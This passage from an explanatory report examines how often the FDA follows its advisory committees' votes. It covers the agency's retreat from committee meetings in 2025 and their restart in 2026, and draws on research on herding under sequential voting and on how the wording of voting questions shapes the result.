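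The FDA disagreed with its committees more often when the members were divided, so a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote predicts the decision better than a narrow one. The FDA may give such votes more weight, or strong evidence may convince both the agency and the committee. The FDA also disagreed more often about safety actions than about new approvals. Zhang and colleagues found no link between disagreement and what public speakers said, members' conflicts of interest or media coverage.

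In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied only human drugs. Across 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021, they found 298 votes that they could compare with an FDA decision. The FDA followed 262 of those votes (88%). When the vote was on a drug's first approval, the FDA approved 142 of the 147 drugs that committees supported (97%) but turned down only 40 of the 60 that they opposed (67%).

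An earlier count by the consulting firm McKinsey showed no such gap. *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, by Ma, Singh and colleagues, examined 63 votes on new drugs from 2001 to 2010. The FDA approved 43 of 49 drugs after a positive vote (88%) and did not approve 12 of 14 after a negative one (86%). But with only 14 negative votes, the true rate at which the FDA followed them could plausibly have been between 57% and 98%, a range that includes Daval and colleagues' 67%.

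### Why the percentages differ

The measured rate of agreement depends heavily on how long researchers wait before recording the FDA's decision. A company can respond to a refusal by running another trial and applying again, but the FDA rarely reverses an approval. Over the years, the FDA therefore approves some drugs it first refused, which turns a disagreement into an agreement if the committee voted for the drug, and an agreement into a disagreement if it voted against.

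Daval and colleagues recorded decisions on first approvals at two points:

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA did not approve after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

Zhang and colleagues stopped counting after one year and found 75%, very close to the 73% in the table. The two studies appear to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers, mostly because they use different deadlines.

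Among drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Companies often had new data by the end of the longer wait, so many of the 20 approvals after negative votes were weak examples of the FDA overriding a committee. Zohydro was a clearer override, because the FDA approved it less than 11 months after the vote.

The later column leaves out eight votes that a second committee vote replaced. In six of those cases, the committee voted no and then yes, and the FDA approved the drug. If these six are included, the FDA eventually approved drugs after 26 of the 66 negative votes. It consulted a committee again in only six of those 26 cases, so outside experts had no chance to judge whether new data justified the other 20 approvals.

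Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, concluded from the gap between 97% and 67% that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs". Her commentary is quoted in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023). She may be right, but the one-year figures show no lean towards approval, and the same gap would appear if the FDA agreed with every vote at the time and companies later returned with better evidence.

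The rate also depends on how a study counts tied votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the FDA followed 75 of 88 committee recommendations within 12 months, or 85%, counting three ties as disagreements. Excluding the ties, as Daval and colleagues did, would raise the rate to 88%.

Sources disagree on the number of meetings. For 2020, Daval and colleagues counted 18 drug meetings, Chaudhry and colleagues 8, and the investment bank Jefferies 5. Daval and colleagues included meetings without a vote on a regulatory decision, while Chaudhry and colleagues excluded meetings without a transcript or a yes-or-no question.

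Comparing only the committee's vote with the FDA's decision also leaves out any conditions attached to them. Committees advised the FDA to wait for trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor, olaparib and, for one type of breast cancer, pembrolizumab. The FDA approved the first two without waiting. It approved pembrolizumab only after the results came in, as the committee had advised, but a count of approvals after negative votes could treat all three as overrides. If the FDA approved a drug for far fewer patients than the committee had in mind, the comparison would still show agreement.

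### A high average with many overrides

The overall rate for first approvals is an average of the rates after positive and negative votes, weighted by how common each kind of vote is. In Daval and colleagues' later count, 71% of the votes were positive and 29% negative:

0.71 × 97% + 0.29 × 67% ≈ 88%

Positive votes dominate this average because they outnumber negative votes by more than two to one. An agency can therefore follow its committees 88% of the time and still approve a third of the drugs they opposed. If the FDA had approved every drug, it would have matched 71% of the votes while overriding every negative one.

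How often the FDA follows negative votes matters more to people who want a committee to stop dangerous products. People worried about good drugs that never reach patients will care more about how often it follows positive votes.

### Why agreement is not influence

A committee influences a decision only if the FDA would have decided differently without it. Two groups that read the same trial data can agree often without either persuading the other. Suppose 80 of 100 applications have evidence so clear that any competent group would reach the same answer, and the committee and the FDA each decide the other 20 by tossing a coin. They would agree on about half of those 20, and so on about 90 of the 100, even if neither knew what the other had decided.

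Daval and colleagues found that, among drugs still awaiting a decision at any given time after a committee vote, those with a positive vote were about nine times as likely to be approved as those with a negative one. They acknowledged that this could be because the advisers persuade the FDA, because they predict what it would do anyway, or because the FDA organises committees to favour the result it wants.

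The agreement rate is even harder to interpret because the FDA chooses which applications to send to committees. It could send mainly difficult ones, which would lower agreement, or mainly ones on which it expects support, which would raise it. Ma and colleagues doubted that the FDA was screening out clear cases, because committees endorsed about the same share of drugs as the agency approved, roughly three-quarters. This is weak evidence, since difficult applications could have the same approval rate as easy ones.

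*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, takes Daval and colleagues' results to mean that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. In 2021, the agency's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine for the general population, and the agency authorised one a few months later without a second meeting. But vote counts cannot establish the agency's motive. Staff may also have thought that another meeting would take too long or add nothing.

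A better test is to compare what FDA reviewers thought before a meeting with what the agency did afterwards. Several cases from 2026 allow this comparison.

### Fewer meetings, and a debate about voting

Ma and colleagues found that 33% of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2001–2005 had gone to a committee, rising to 41% in 2006–2010. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the share then fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

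Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings on first approvals fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. The pandemic may have contributed, but the FDA could hold meetings online, and the decline had started earlier. Daval and colleagues also suggested that the agency had become more selective, wanted to save the cost of preparation, or was relying more on its own staff and on experts from industry.

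The meetings that remained were more likely to include a vote. In 2011 the committees held 14 meetings without a vote on a regulatory decision, but in 2021 they held only one. Robert Califf, the former FDA commissioner, once suggested that committees might do better to deliberate without voting on products, according to KFF Health News. In June 2024 the agency held a public meeting on how to improve its use of committees.

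Discussion without a vote has an advantage, because a vote alone can leave out members' reasons. The 11–2 vote against Zohydro, for example, did not record that many members objected to weak controls on all long-acting opioids. But a vote makes members commit to a position, and it lets outsiders see when the FDA has gone against their advice. If committees only talked, officials could find some support in the transcript for almost any decision. In 2023, Kanter had already named the abolition of voting as one reason to worry about a bias towards approval.

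### The retreat of 2025

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs because he did not think they were needed. He wanted committees to consider questions that affect many companies, such as which outcomes to measure in trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. By then the FDA had held seven committee meetings since President Trump returned to office in January, compared with 22 in the same period of 2024.

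Tidmarsh's proposal was a sharp change from what Marty Makary, the commissioner, had said before taking the job. In 2022 Makary had attacked the FDA for approving Covid boosters for 12- to 15-year-olds without consulting its vaccine committee. As commissioner, he partly replaced the committees with panels of scientists he had picked. Tidmarsh later appeared to retreat from his remarks, but the FDA held no further committee meetings on drug applications that year. He resigned in November during an investigation into his conduct.

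In 2025, the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases (Zusduri, SI-6603 and Blenrep), according to a Jefferies count reported by BioSpace. That rate, 43%, was far above the 16% Jefferies had found for 2020–2024, but seven cases are very few. If the underlying rate were still 16%, three or more overrides would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Two of the three overrides also followed narrow votes, after which the FDA disagrees with its advisers more often.

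In July 2025, an FDA committee voted 10–1 that the companies behind the antipsychotic Rexulti had not shown that it worked for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the FDA refused the application in September. After the July meeting, nine months passed without another on a drug application, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. The vaccine advisers still met in October 2025 and March 2026 to discuss which virus strains to use in vaccines.

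Officials' doubts about committees were one cause of the gap, but the FDA was also poorly equipped to organise meetings. It had lost about 3,500 staff in early 2025. At least ten people held the top posts at its two main review centres between the start of 2025 and Makary's departure in May 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. Even before the gap, a hiring freeze had kept the agency from recruiting specialists as temporary members for a cancer meeting in May 2025.

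### The 2026 votes and what followed

The restart came on 30 April 2026, when the cancer committee considered two AstraZeneca drugs. As McKenzie reported, it voted 7–1 in favour of a new use for Truqap, in prostate cancer, and 6–3 against the breast cancer drug camizestrant. More votes followed that summer. By December the FDA had decided on at least four of the year's products:

| Product | FDA reviewers' view before the meeting | Committee's vote | FDA's decision |
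|---|---|---|---|
| Camizestrant, for breast cancer | Questioned the trial's design | 6–3 against, April | Accelerated approval, September |
| mFlusiva, an influenza vaccine | Largely positive | 9–0 in favour, twice, June | Approval, August |
| Deramiocel, for Duchenne heart disease | Negative | 9–3 against, July | Refusal, November |
| RP1 (Tudriqev), for melanoma | Negative | 10–3 in favour, July | Accelerated approval, August |

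The FDA followed the committee on three of the four products, but the vote clearly affected the outcome in only one.

Reviewers wanted to refuse RP1, Replimune's melanoma drug, for a third time because they thought the company had not fixed the problems behind the first two refusals. A director at the FDA's biologics centre overruled them. According to an agency memo described in BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*, the committee's support was a major reason. The director might have been looking for grounds to approve the drug anyway, but overruling the reviewers would have been harder if the committee had agreed with them.

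It is too early to know whether the change was for the better. FDA (2026) reports that tumours shrank in 24% of 91 evaluated patients and that the median response lasted 14.1 months, but the trial had no comparison group. One radiologist who voted yes called the data "messy", according to BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*. The main results of the confirmatory trial are expected in September 2030.

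The unanimous vote on Moderna's influenza vaccine, mFlusiva, matched the FDA's decision but may not have caused it. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review the application. Vinay Prasad, then head of the biologics centre, objected that the control group had not received the best available standard of care. The agency reversed its refusal about two weeks later, and Prasad left at the end of April. In June the reviewers published a briefing document that noted some gaps, including a lack of data on frail adults, but concluded that the vaccine had met all its planned criteria for success, BioSpace reported.

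The committee then voted 9–0 for ordinary approval of Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine in people aged 50 to 64 and 9–0 for accelerated approval in those aged 65 and over. On 5 August the FDA approved the vaccine on those terms. The main trial had enrolled more than 40,000 adults and found the vaccine 26.6% more effective than a standard-dose flu vaccine, according to The Straits Times' *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026). For the older group, Moderna also had data showing that its vaccine produced a stronger antibody response than a high-dose one, and the company agreed to run another study to confirm the benefit.

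The main obstacle was gone before the committee met, so the FDA would probably have approved mFlusiva without a vote. The meeting may still have been useful, because officials had changed their position so abruptly that outsiders had reason to doubt them. *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine* (Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell, 2026) notes that the administration had cancelled 22 mRNA projects worth about $500 million the year before.

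The FDA approved camizestrant against its committee's advice, though it did more than repeat its first reading of the data. The trial tested patients' blood for a mutation that makes tumours resistant to treatment, and switched patients to camizestrant when the mutation appeared, before scans showed growth. The risk of progression or death fell by 56%. But the committee had to decide whether switching early gave patients a meaningful benefit, and several members thought the evidence was too weak to change practice. Committee member Stanley Lipkowitz of the National Cancer Institute said he would have voted yes if patients had lived longer (BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod*).

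After the vote, the FDA asked AstraZeneca for more analyses and postponed its decision so it could review them, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*. It granted accelerated approval on 4 September. The agency accepted that nobody had yet confirmed whether switching early gave a meaningful benefit, and it required further studies (FDA, 2026). It therefore shared the committee's main doubt but judged that the drug could go on sale while AstraZeneca resolved it.

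Deramiocel came before a committee a year later than planned. Prasad had cancelled a meeting on it in July 2025, and the FDA then refused the drug without one. The company, Capricor, published a reply to the refusal letter. *KXCO's Model Books Are Three for Three on FDA Decisions* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the FDA refused deramiocel again on 20 November, after the 2026 vote. The article is a weak source because it promotes its author's investment picks, but BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* confirms that a decision was due that month. If the report is right, the committee did not change the outcome, but Capricor got to argue its case in public before the second refusal.

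Even after the restart, committees do not reliably reject products with weak evidence. In July 2026 another panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or beneficial. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) called the result a victory for the agenda of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary.

It is also unclear how long the restart will last. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. The next acting commissioner could easily share Tidmarsh's view of committees.

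### The case for and against fewer panels

The main argument for convening fewer panels is that they take a lot of work and seldom change a decision. Citeline's *US Advisory Committees* reported that, hours before the FDA announced the April 2026 meeting, a senior official complained that committees were slow, costly and full of "pomp and flash", and that members did not do their homework. An agency short of staff has to take the workload seriously, since reviewers preparing for one meeting are not reviewing other drugs. Tidmarsh's alternative also has some merit, because a single discussion of how to measure benefit in Duchenne could guide several companies before they spend money on trials.

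Tidmarsh also argued, less convincingly, that panels had become redundant because the FDA now publishes its refusal letters, including a batch of 89 in September 2025. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that the letters explain decisions the FDA has already made, whereas it holds meetings to get advice before deciding. The FDA also sends these letters only when it turns a drug down, so they would not have helped anyone question the approval of aducanumab.

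Supporters of the panels say outside experts ask questions neither the company nor the agency has considered. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, told KFF Health News that the FDA often uses committees to help settle disputes among its own staff. RP1 fits both arguments. Shahriar Minokadeh, a former anaesthesiologist, wrote in an opinion piece that specialists on the RP1 committee had corrected errors in the FDA reviewers' analysis. But the reviewers still wanted to refuse the drug after the meeting.

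The panels can be worthwhile even if the FDA usually agrees with them. If only one meeting in ten changes a decision, the FDA cannot know in advance which one it will be, and the harm from a single wrong decision about a widely used drug could far outweigh the expense of ten meetings. The agency could save effort by not holding meetings on applications where its reviewers agree and the evidence is clear. But it would have to choose those applications itself, and officials who are confident in a mistaken view are unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

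## Voting one after another or all at once

The FDA followed 97.4% of its committees' unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. But the members behind a unanimous vote may not have reached their opinions separately. Until the summer of 2007 they voted aloud in turn, so the last member to vote had heard everyone else's vote. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a member whom the chair asked to vote first on Vioxx in 1999: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

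### How two early mistakes can decide a vote

Suppose eleven members must judge a drug that is as likely to deserve approval as refusal. Each has a private opinion with a 70% chance of being right, and one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. If they all vote at once, the majority is right whenever at least six members are right. Adding up the chances of six, seven and so on up to eleven correct votes gives

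Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11−*k*), for *k* = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of eleven. The committee is right about 92% of the time, although each member is right only 70% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

Suppose the same members vote in turn. Each wants their own vote to be right and knows only their own opinion and the earlier votes. The first member votes according to their opinion. If the second member disagrees, the two opinions cancel out, and I assume they then vote for their own view. The second vote therefore also reveals that member's own opinion.

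If the first two votes match, the third member has at most their own opinion to weigh against two others, so it is rational to copy the first two. The copied vote gives the fourth member no new information, so the fourth and every later member are in the same position as the third.

| First two opinions | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Everyone else copies, and the committee is right |
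| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Everyone else copies, and the committee is wrong |
| One of each | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% | The votes cancel out, and the next two members start afresh |

There can be up to five such pairs. If all five split, the eleventh member decides alone. The chance of a correct majority is then

0.49 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³ + 0.42⁴) + 0.42⁵ × 0.7 ≈ 0.84

Voting one after another has roughly doubled the chance of a wrong recommendation, from 8% to 16%. When the first two members are wrong, the other nine would outvote them 73% of the time if they voted independently, but never if they copied the first two.

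The members in this example take earlier votes into account to be right more often, not because they are lazy or timid. Doing so raises the third member's chance of being right from 70% to 78%, but later voters never learn what the third member thought. The committee is unanimous 58% of the time, and 16% of those unanimous votes are wrong. Eleven members voting independently would be unanimous only 2% of the time, and then they would almost certainly be right.

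The 84% figure depends on what members do when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they tossed a coin instead of following their own opinion, the figure would fall to about 75%.

Real committees differ from the example in two important ways. Members read the same briefing documents, so all eleven could miss a flaw that the documents don't reveal, whichever voting rule they use. They also talk for hours before they vote, so the third member can find out why the first two hold their views.

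### Why the FDA changed the vote but kept it public

The FDA's change to simultaneous voting came after the dispute over Vioxx and the panel members who had consulted for drug companies. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) describes it as one of several committee reforms that followed advice from the Institute of Medicine and pressure from Congress. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives three reasons for simultaneous voting. Early votes could create "momentum", especially in front of a passionate audience. Remarks during the vote could sway members who had not yet voted. Those remarks could also change the meaning of the question, so that members were no longer all answering the same one.

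Committees began voting simultaneously at the end of July or the start of August 2007, before the FDA issued its draft guidance that November. Some used a show of hands at first, which still let a hesitant member see how others were voting. RPM Report's *Stand Up and Be Counted* remarked that not everyone seemed to know about the change. Electronic buttons later became standard.

A secret ballot would also have stopped members from copying each other. The FDA dismissed the idea in one sentence, because it thought people should be able to know which expert holds each opinion. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, found no sign that anyone had seriously proposed secrecy, even though the worry at the time was that companies were influencing votes. They suggest three further reasons why nobody did, which they inferred from the committees' situation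 rather than from FDA documents.

Following the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, Urfalino and Costa distinguish a committee member who depends on a company from one who shares its interests. A researcher who hopes to run a company's next trial might fear punishment for voting no, and a secret ballot would protect them. But a shareholder gains from approval whether or not anyone knows how they voted. Both the FDA and its critics tended to think of financial ties as shared interests. Public voting at least lets outsiders compare members' votes with their interests.

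Secrecy would also have failed often, because a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted. Urfalino and Costa examined 38 votes that six committees held between January 2005 and July 2007, and 17 were unanimous. Finally, the committees exist partly to make the FDA's decisions credible, and a secret vote that went against the prevailing view in a public discussion would have aroused suspicion.

Urfalino and Costa thought that replacing spoken votes mattered as much as ending voting in turn. Members who voted aloud could attach conditions to a yes or no. In the 17–15 vote for Vioxx in 2005, four of the seventeen yes votes came with conditions that seemed to change the question. One member said yes only at a lower dose, another only for children, and two wanted unspecified restrictions. If two of these four had voted no, the majority would have been against Vioxx.

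A member voting by button has to answer the question as it stands and add any conditions afterwards. This could make unanimous votes less common even if members had never copied each other, because someone who used to say "yes, but" might now press "no".

### Estimating how many votes were copied

Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs from transcripts dating from 1996 to August 2014. Committees voted sequentially on 375 of these and simultaneously on 438. They were unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting and 29% under simultaneous voting, and the average share of yes votes fell from 66% to 61%. Under sequential voting, a member was also about six percentage points more likely to vote the same way as the previous member, after adjustment for differences between the questions and the members.

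These comparisons are consistent with herding, but members can also agree because the evidence is clear. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model of how a member decides. Each member receives a private signal, a number from 0 to 1, with higher values favouring yes. They vote yes if the signal is above a cutoff:

cutoff = ½ + (π − μ) / [2τ(π + μ − 2πμ)]

Here μ is the probability a member assigns to yes being the right answer before considering their private signal. The standard of proof π is how sure they must be to vote yes, and τ is the precision of their signal. An "expressive" member always starts from the committee's shared initial belief. A "herd" member updates μ after hearing each vote.

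Newham and Midjord estimated an average τ of 1.26, which means a private signal points the wrong way 20% of the time, and an average π of 0.58. If the committee starts evenly balanced, with μ at 0.5, the cutoff is 0.56. Suppose several yes votes raise a herd member's μ to 0.8. The cutoff drops to 0.31, and a member with a signal of 0.4, who would have voted no without seeing the earlier votes, now votes yes. Newham and Midjord count this as a herd vote. A member with a signal of 0.7 would vote yes in either case, so they don't count that vote as a herd vote, even if the member listened to everyone before them.

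This is why many members can be willing to herd while few votes change. The estimates suggest that 48% of members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, or one vote on a committee of eleven. An earlier version of the work, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018), put the shares at 46% of members and 17% of those members' votes, or about 8% of all votes.

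The 9% figure comes from a simulation, since nobody can observe how a member would have voted under the other procedure. Newham and Midjord simulated the same members voting both ways and counted the votes that differed. A single changed vote can make a committee unanimous by removing the only dissent. In simulations where the committee initially leaned towards yes (μ = 0.8), sequential voting raised the rate of unanimity from 28.5% to 42.6%. This 14-point increase is somewhat smaller than the real difference of 19 points.

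The model separates herding from ordinary agreement by comparing simultaneous votes, in which members cannot copy each other, with sequential votes, where the exact order shows how members respond to each other. This comparison works only if members before and after 2007 were otherwise similar, after adjusting for recorded differences.

Temporary members were more prone to herding than standing ones, with estimated shares of 55% and 38%. First-time members were also more likely to vote with the majority so far. When temporary members copy others' votes, the FDA could lose the expertise it invited them to provide. Patient representatives seemed the least inclined to follow others, at 32%, though that estimate is very uncertain.

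Newham and Midjord also used the model to compare how well the two procedures inform the FDA, assuming that the agency learns from every member's vote. Simultaneous voting did better on average. They attribute the difference to rare herds in the wrong direction, though herds can also form in the right one. The advantage was larger when members had poor information, or when they didn't consider that an earlier vote might itself be a copy.

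This result is about simulated drugs, because the data do not show which real drugs deserved approval. The model also assumes that every member wants their own vote to be correct. A junior member who votes with a famous colleague to avoid an argument could look just like one who learned from the colleague's vote.

### How the discussion changed

Newham and Midjord's model does not include discussion. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* starts from the idea that the voting procedure affects what members do before the vote. Asking a colleague to explain an unfamiliar point takes effort and can reveal one's own ignorance. Under sequential voting, most members could expect to hear some of their colleagues' conclusions, often with reasons, without asking and before they had to decide. Simultaneous voting removed that opportunity, so a member who wanted to know what the others thought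 had to ask during the discussion.

The researchers tested this on 1,091 voting questions from 563 meetings about specific drugs and devices between 1999 and 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% before the change to 26% after it. When the researchers adjusted for differences in the type of product, the length of the meeting, the wording and number of questions, and the members' backgrounds and financial conflicts, they estimated a smaller fall, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

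They measured the variety of a discussion with software that places words in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. The words used in a meeting form a cloud in this space, and a cloud with a larger volume means more variety. A meeting that stays on heart attacks produces a smaller cloud than one that also covers trial design, patients' daily lives and doctors' habits.

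After August 2007 the clouds grew. The estimated growth is equivalent to an average increase of 3.3% in the spread along each dimension, and it was statistically clear. The spread shrank slightly along the five dimensions with the most variation but grew along 93 of the other 95, which suggests that members raised more side issues.

The researchers then asked how much of the fall in unanimity went with this change. They worked in log-odds, a scale on which statistical models can add and subtract effects on a probability. The switch to simultaneous voting lowered the log-odds of a unanimous vote by 0.528. Once they included the variety of the discussion, the remaining effect of the switch was 0.247, and the part that ran through discussion was 0.273:

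0.273 / (0.273 + 0.247) = 52.5%

So they attributed slightly more than half of the fall to more varied discussion. They could not distinguish the remaining effect from zero, but the margin of error also includes an effect large enough to account for the whole fall, so the result does not rule out herding.

Other changes in the transcripts fit the theory that members were trying harder to learn from each other. The share of questions that mentioned a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. According to language software, members spoke more positively and spontaneously, and differed less in how confident they sounded. The study also found fewer withdrawals and fewer new boxed warnings among drugs that committees had recommended under the new procedure.

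### Copying at the vote or less effort before it

The two explanations differ about when the old procedure caused harm. If members copied earlier votes, a committee could have a good discussion and still lose a dissenting opinion once the first few members had voted. If members instead made less effort before the vote, the committee might never have heard the dissenting opinion, and hiding members' votes from each other would not have recovered it.

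Both teams found evidence for the part of the process they examined, but neither fully tested the other's explanation. Newham and Midjord did not measure discussion. A poor discussion could leave all the members with the same view, which would make neighbouring votes match even without copying. Agreement that grew as the vote went round the table would be stronger evidence of copying, but their simple comparisons showed only a faint trend. The *Management Science* researchers did not track how each vote depended on those before it, and they could not vary the discussion independently of everything else. A difficult application might give members more to discuss and also divide them, so some of the effect the researchers credit to discussion may come from the difficulty of the application.

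The estimates are also hard to reconcile. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, herding alone produces most of the observed difference in unanimity, which leaves little for discussion to explain. The studies use different samples and methods, so we can't easily divide the fall in unanimity between herding and discussion. Both effects probably occurred, since a member who plans to listen to the early votes has less reason to ask questions beforehand.

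The FDA's own guidance provides an alternative to the effort explanation. In the document that recommended simultaneous voting, the FDA also told chairs to encourage a "robust discussion" and to ask for every member's views before the vote. Chairs who followed these instructions would have made discussion more varied and speaking time more equal, whatever the members' incentives. Better discussion could still reduce unanimity under this explanation, but a committee might get the same benefit from a good chair without changing how it votes.

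Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, offer separate evidence that discussion matters. They used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to model how members learn from the company's and FDA staff's answers to their questions. When they simulated shorter question periods, or none, the chance of a correct recommendation generally fell a lot. They also estimated that most committees kept asking questions until nearly everyone was ready to stop, which would make it hard to silence a lone sceptic.

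In Canen and Iaryczower's model, all members hear the answers to questions at once, whereas Newham and Midjord assume that members hold private information. Committees voted simultaneously for nearly the whole period, so Canen and Iaryczower cannot tell how sequential voting affected discussion. But if they are right, an agency that introduced simultaneous voting and also cut the time for questions could easily get worse advice.

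### Every committee changed at once

All FDA advisory committees were supposed to change their voting procedure in the same summer, so researchers can only compare earlier meetings with later ones. Anything else that changed around 2007 could have caused some of the difference between them.

The most serious problem is the conflict-of-interest rules. The FDA proposed tighter limits on members' financial interests in March 2007, and Congress restricted waivers that year. McGuireWoods' *New FDA Advisory Committee Guidelines* (2008) describes a package issued in August 2008 that covered conflicts, waivers and voting together. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* finds that the average expertise of members fell sharply after the law excluded people with financial conflicts.

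Members with less expertise would disagree more often even if they voted and talked in the same way as before. If eleven members vote independently, lowering each one's chance of being right from 80% to 75% lowers the chance that all of them are right from 8.6% to 4.2%. Some of the fall in unanimity might therefore reflect worse information rather than more independent votes.

The results held when the *Management Science* researchers controlled for the value of members' financial conflicts, compared meetings under the same chair, and looked at committees in which at least 75% of members had served both before and after the change. This makes a change of personnel a less likely explanation. In their data, committees with more financial conflicts had more varied discussions, so excluding conflicted members should have made discussion narrower.

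The results also held when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the switch. Nearly all the earlier meetings in that period came after the Vioxx scandal broke, so it is less likely that the scandal explains the results by having made members more willing to object. Of Urfalino and Costa's 38 votes between 2005 and mid-2007, 45% were still unanimous, which also suggests the scandal was not the cause, although the sample is small.

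None of these checks can separate the effect of the new voting procedure from the effect of other instructions the same members received at the same time. The *Management Science* sample includes 116 evaluations of new drugs before the switch and 215 after it, and the mix of applications the FDA sent to committees may also have changed between the two periods in ways the researchers' controls missed.

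The FDA could have learned much more by introducing the procedure in a randomly chosen half of its committees a year before the rest. Comparing the two groups over that year would have removed most of these doubts, provided the agency had given every chair the same instructions about discussion.

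## How the wording of the question steers the vote

Simultaneous voting stops members from copying each other, but the FDA still decides what they vote on. In February 1998 a committee reviewed an antibiotic called Synercid for four kinds of infection. One involved enterococcus bacteria that resist vancomycin, an important older antibiotic. The ten members voted 7–3 that the company had not shown Synercid to be safe and effective for this use, but 9–1 to recommend approving it. At least six members must have voted no on safety and effectiveness and yes on approval. *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees* (Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie, 2019) reports that the two votes came out much the same for the other three infections.

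### Facts, legal standards and actions

A voting question can ask about a fact, such as whether a drug slows a disease; a legal standard, such as whether there is "substantial evidence" of effectiveness; or an action, usually whether the FDA should approve the drug. A member can consistently answer yes to some of these and no to others. They might think that a drug probably works, that one small trial falls short of substantial evidence, and that dying patients should have the drug anyway. The Synercid panel may have reasoned this way, since few drugs worked against resistant enterococcus.

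The FDA has no consistent practice for wording the questions it puts to committees. Gulfo and colleagues examined 144 meetings on drugs and biologics between January 2011 and August 2016. The FDA asked directly whether it should approve the product at only 20% of them. The share rises to 66% if indirect questions are included, such as whether the benefits and risks support approval, so about a third of the panels never voted on approval. The heart and kidney division asked directly at every meeting, but the cancer division asked directly at only one of its 25. Anyone who compares votes with FDA decisions therefore often has to guess what a vote on effectiveness implies about approval.

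Panels on medical devices used to choose between approval, approval with conditions and refusal. In May 2010 the FDA replaced that choice with separate votes on safety, effectiveness and the balance of benefit and risk. It said that panels' discussions had not always matched their final votes, and that members knew more about science than about regulation. Gulfo and colleagues found this unconvincing, because panels had already discussed the science at length and the law calls for a recommendation on approval. Separate votes show which of the three questions led to a panel's objection, but the FDA no longer learns from the vote whether a condition, such as training for doctors, would have satisfied the members who voted no.

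### The threshold behind a yes

Every yes or no implies some view of how sure is sure enough. Let *p* be the probability, in a member's opinion, that the product is good. Let *C* be the loss from approving a bad product, and *O* the loss from refusing a good one. Approval has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and refusal has an expected loss of *p* × *O*. Approval is the better choice when the first is smaller, which is when

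*p* > *C* / (*C* + *O*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, it is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The earlier rule for early approval, *p* × *B* > *H*, is the same as this one with *C* = *H* and *O* = *B* − *H*.

Suppose two members both think a drug has a 70% chance of being good. The one who considers a wrong approval and a wrong rejection equally bad votes yes, and the one who considers a wrong approval four times worse votes no. Their votes split even though they agree about the evidence. Two members who disagree about the evidence can also both vote yes because their thresholds differ. When the FDA asks whether it should approve a drug without stating a threshold, the votes reflect both scientific opinion and values. Members' explanations after the vote help separate the two, though few people explain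 themselves in probabilities.

Asking only about facts does not remove the problem, because a member who is 70% sure that a drug works still has to decide whether that is sure enough to vote yes. Newham and Midjord estimate that the average standard of proof was 0.58, which implies that a typical member treated a wrong yes as about 1.4 times as bad as a wrong no, although that average covers many kinds of question.

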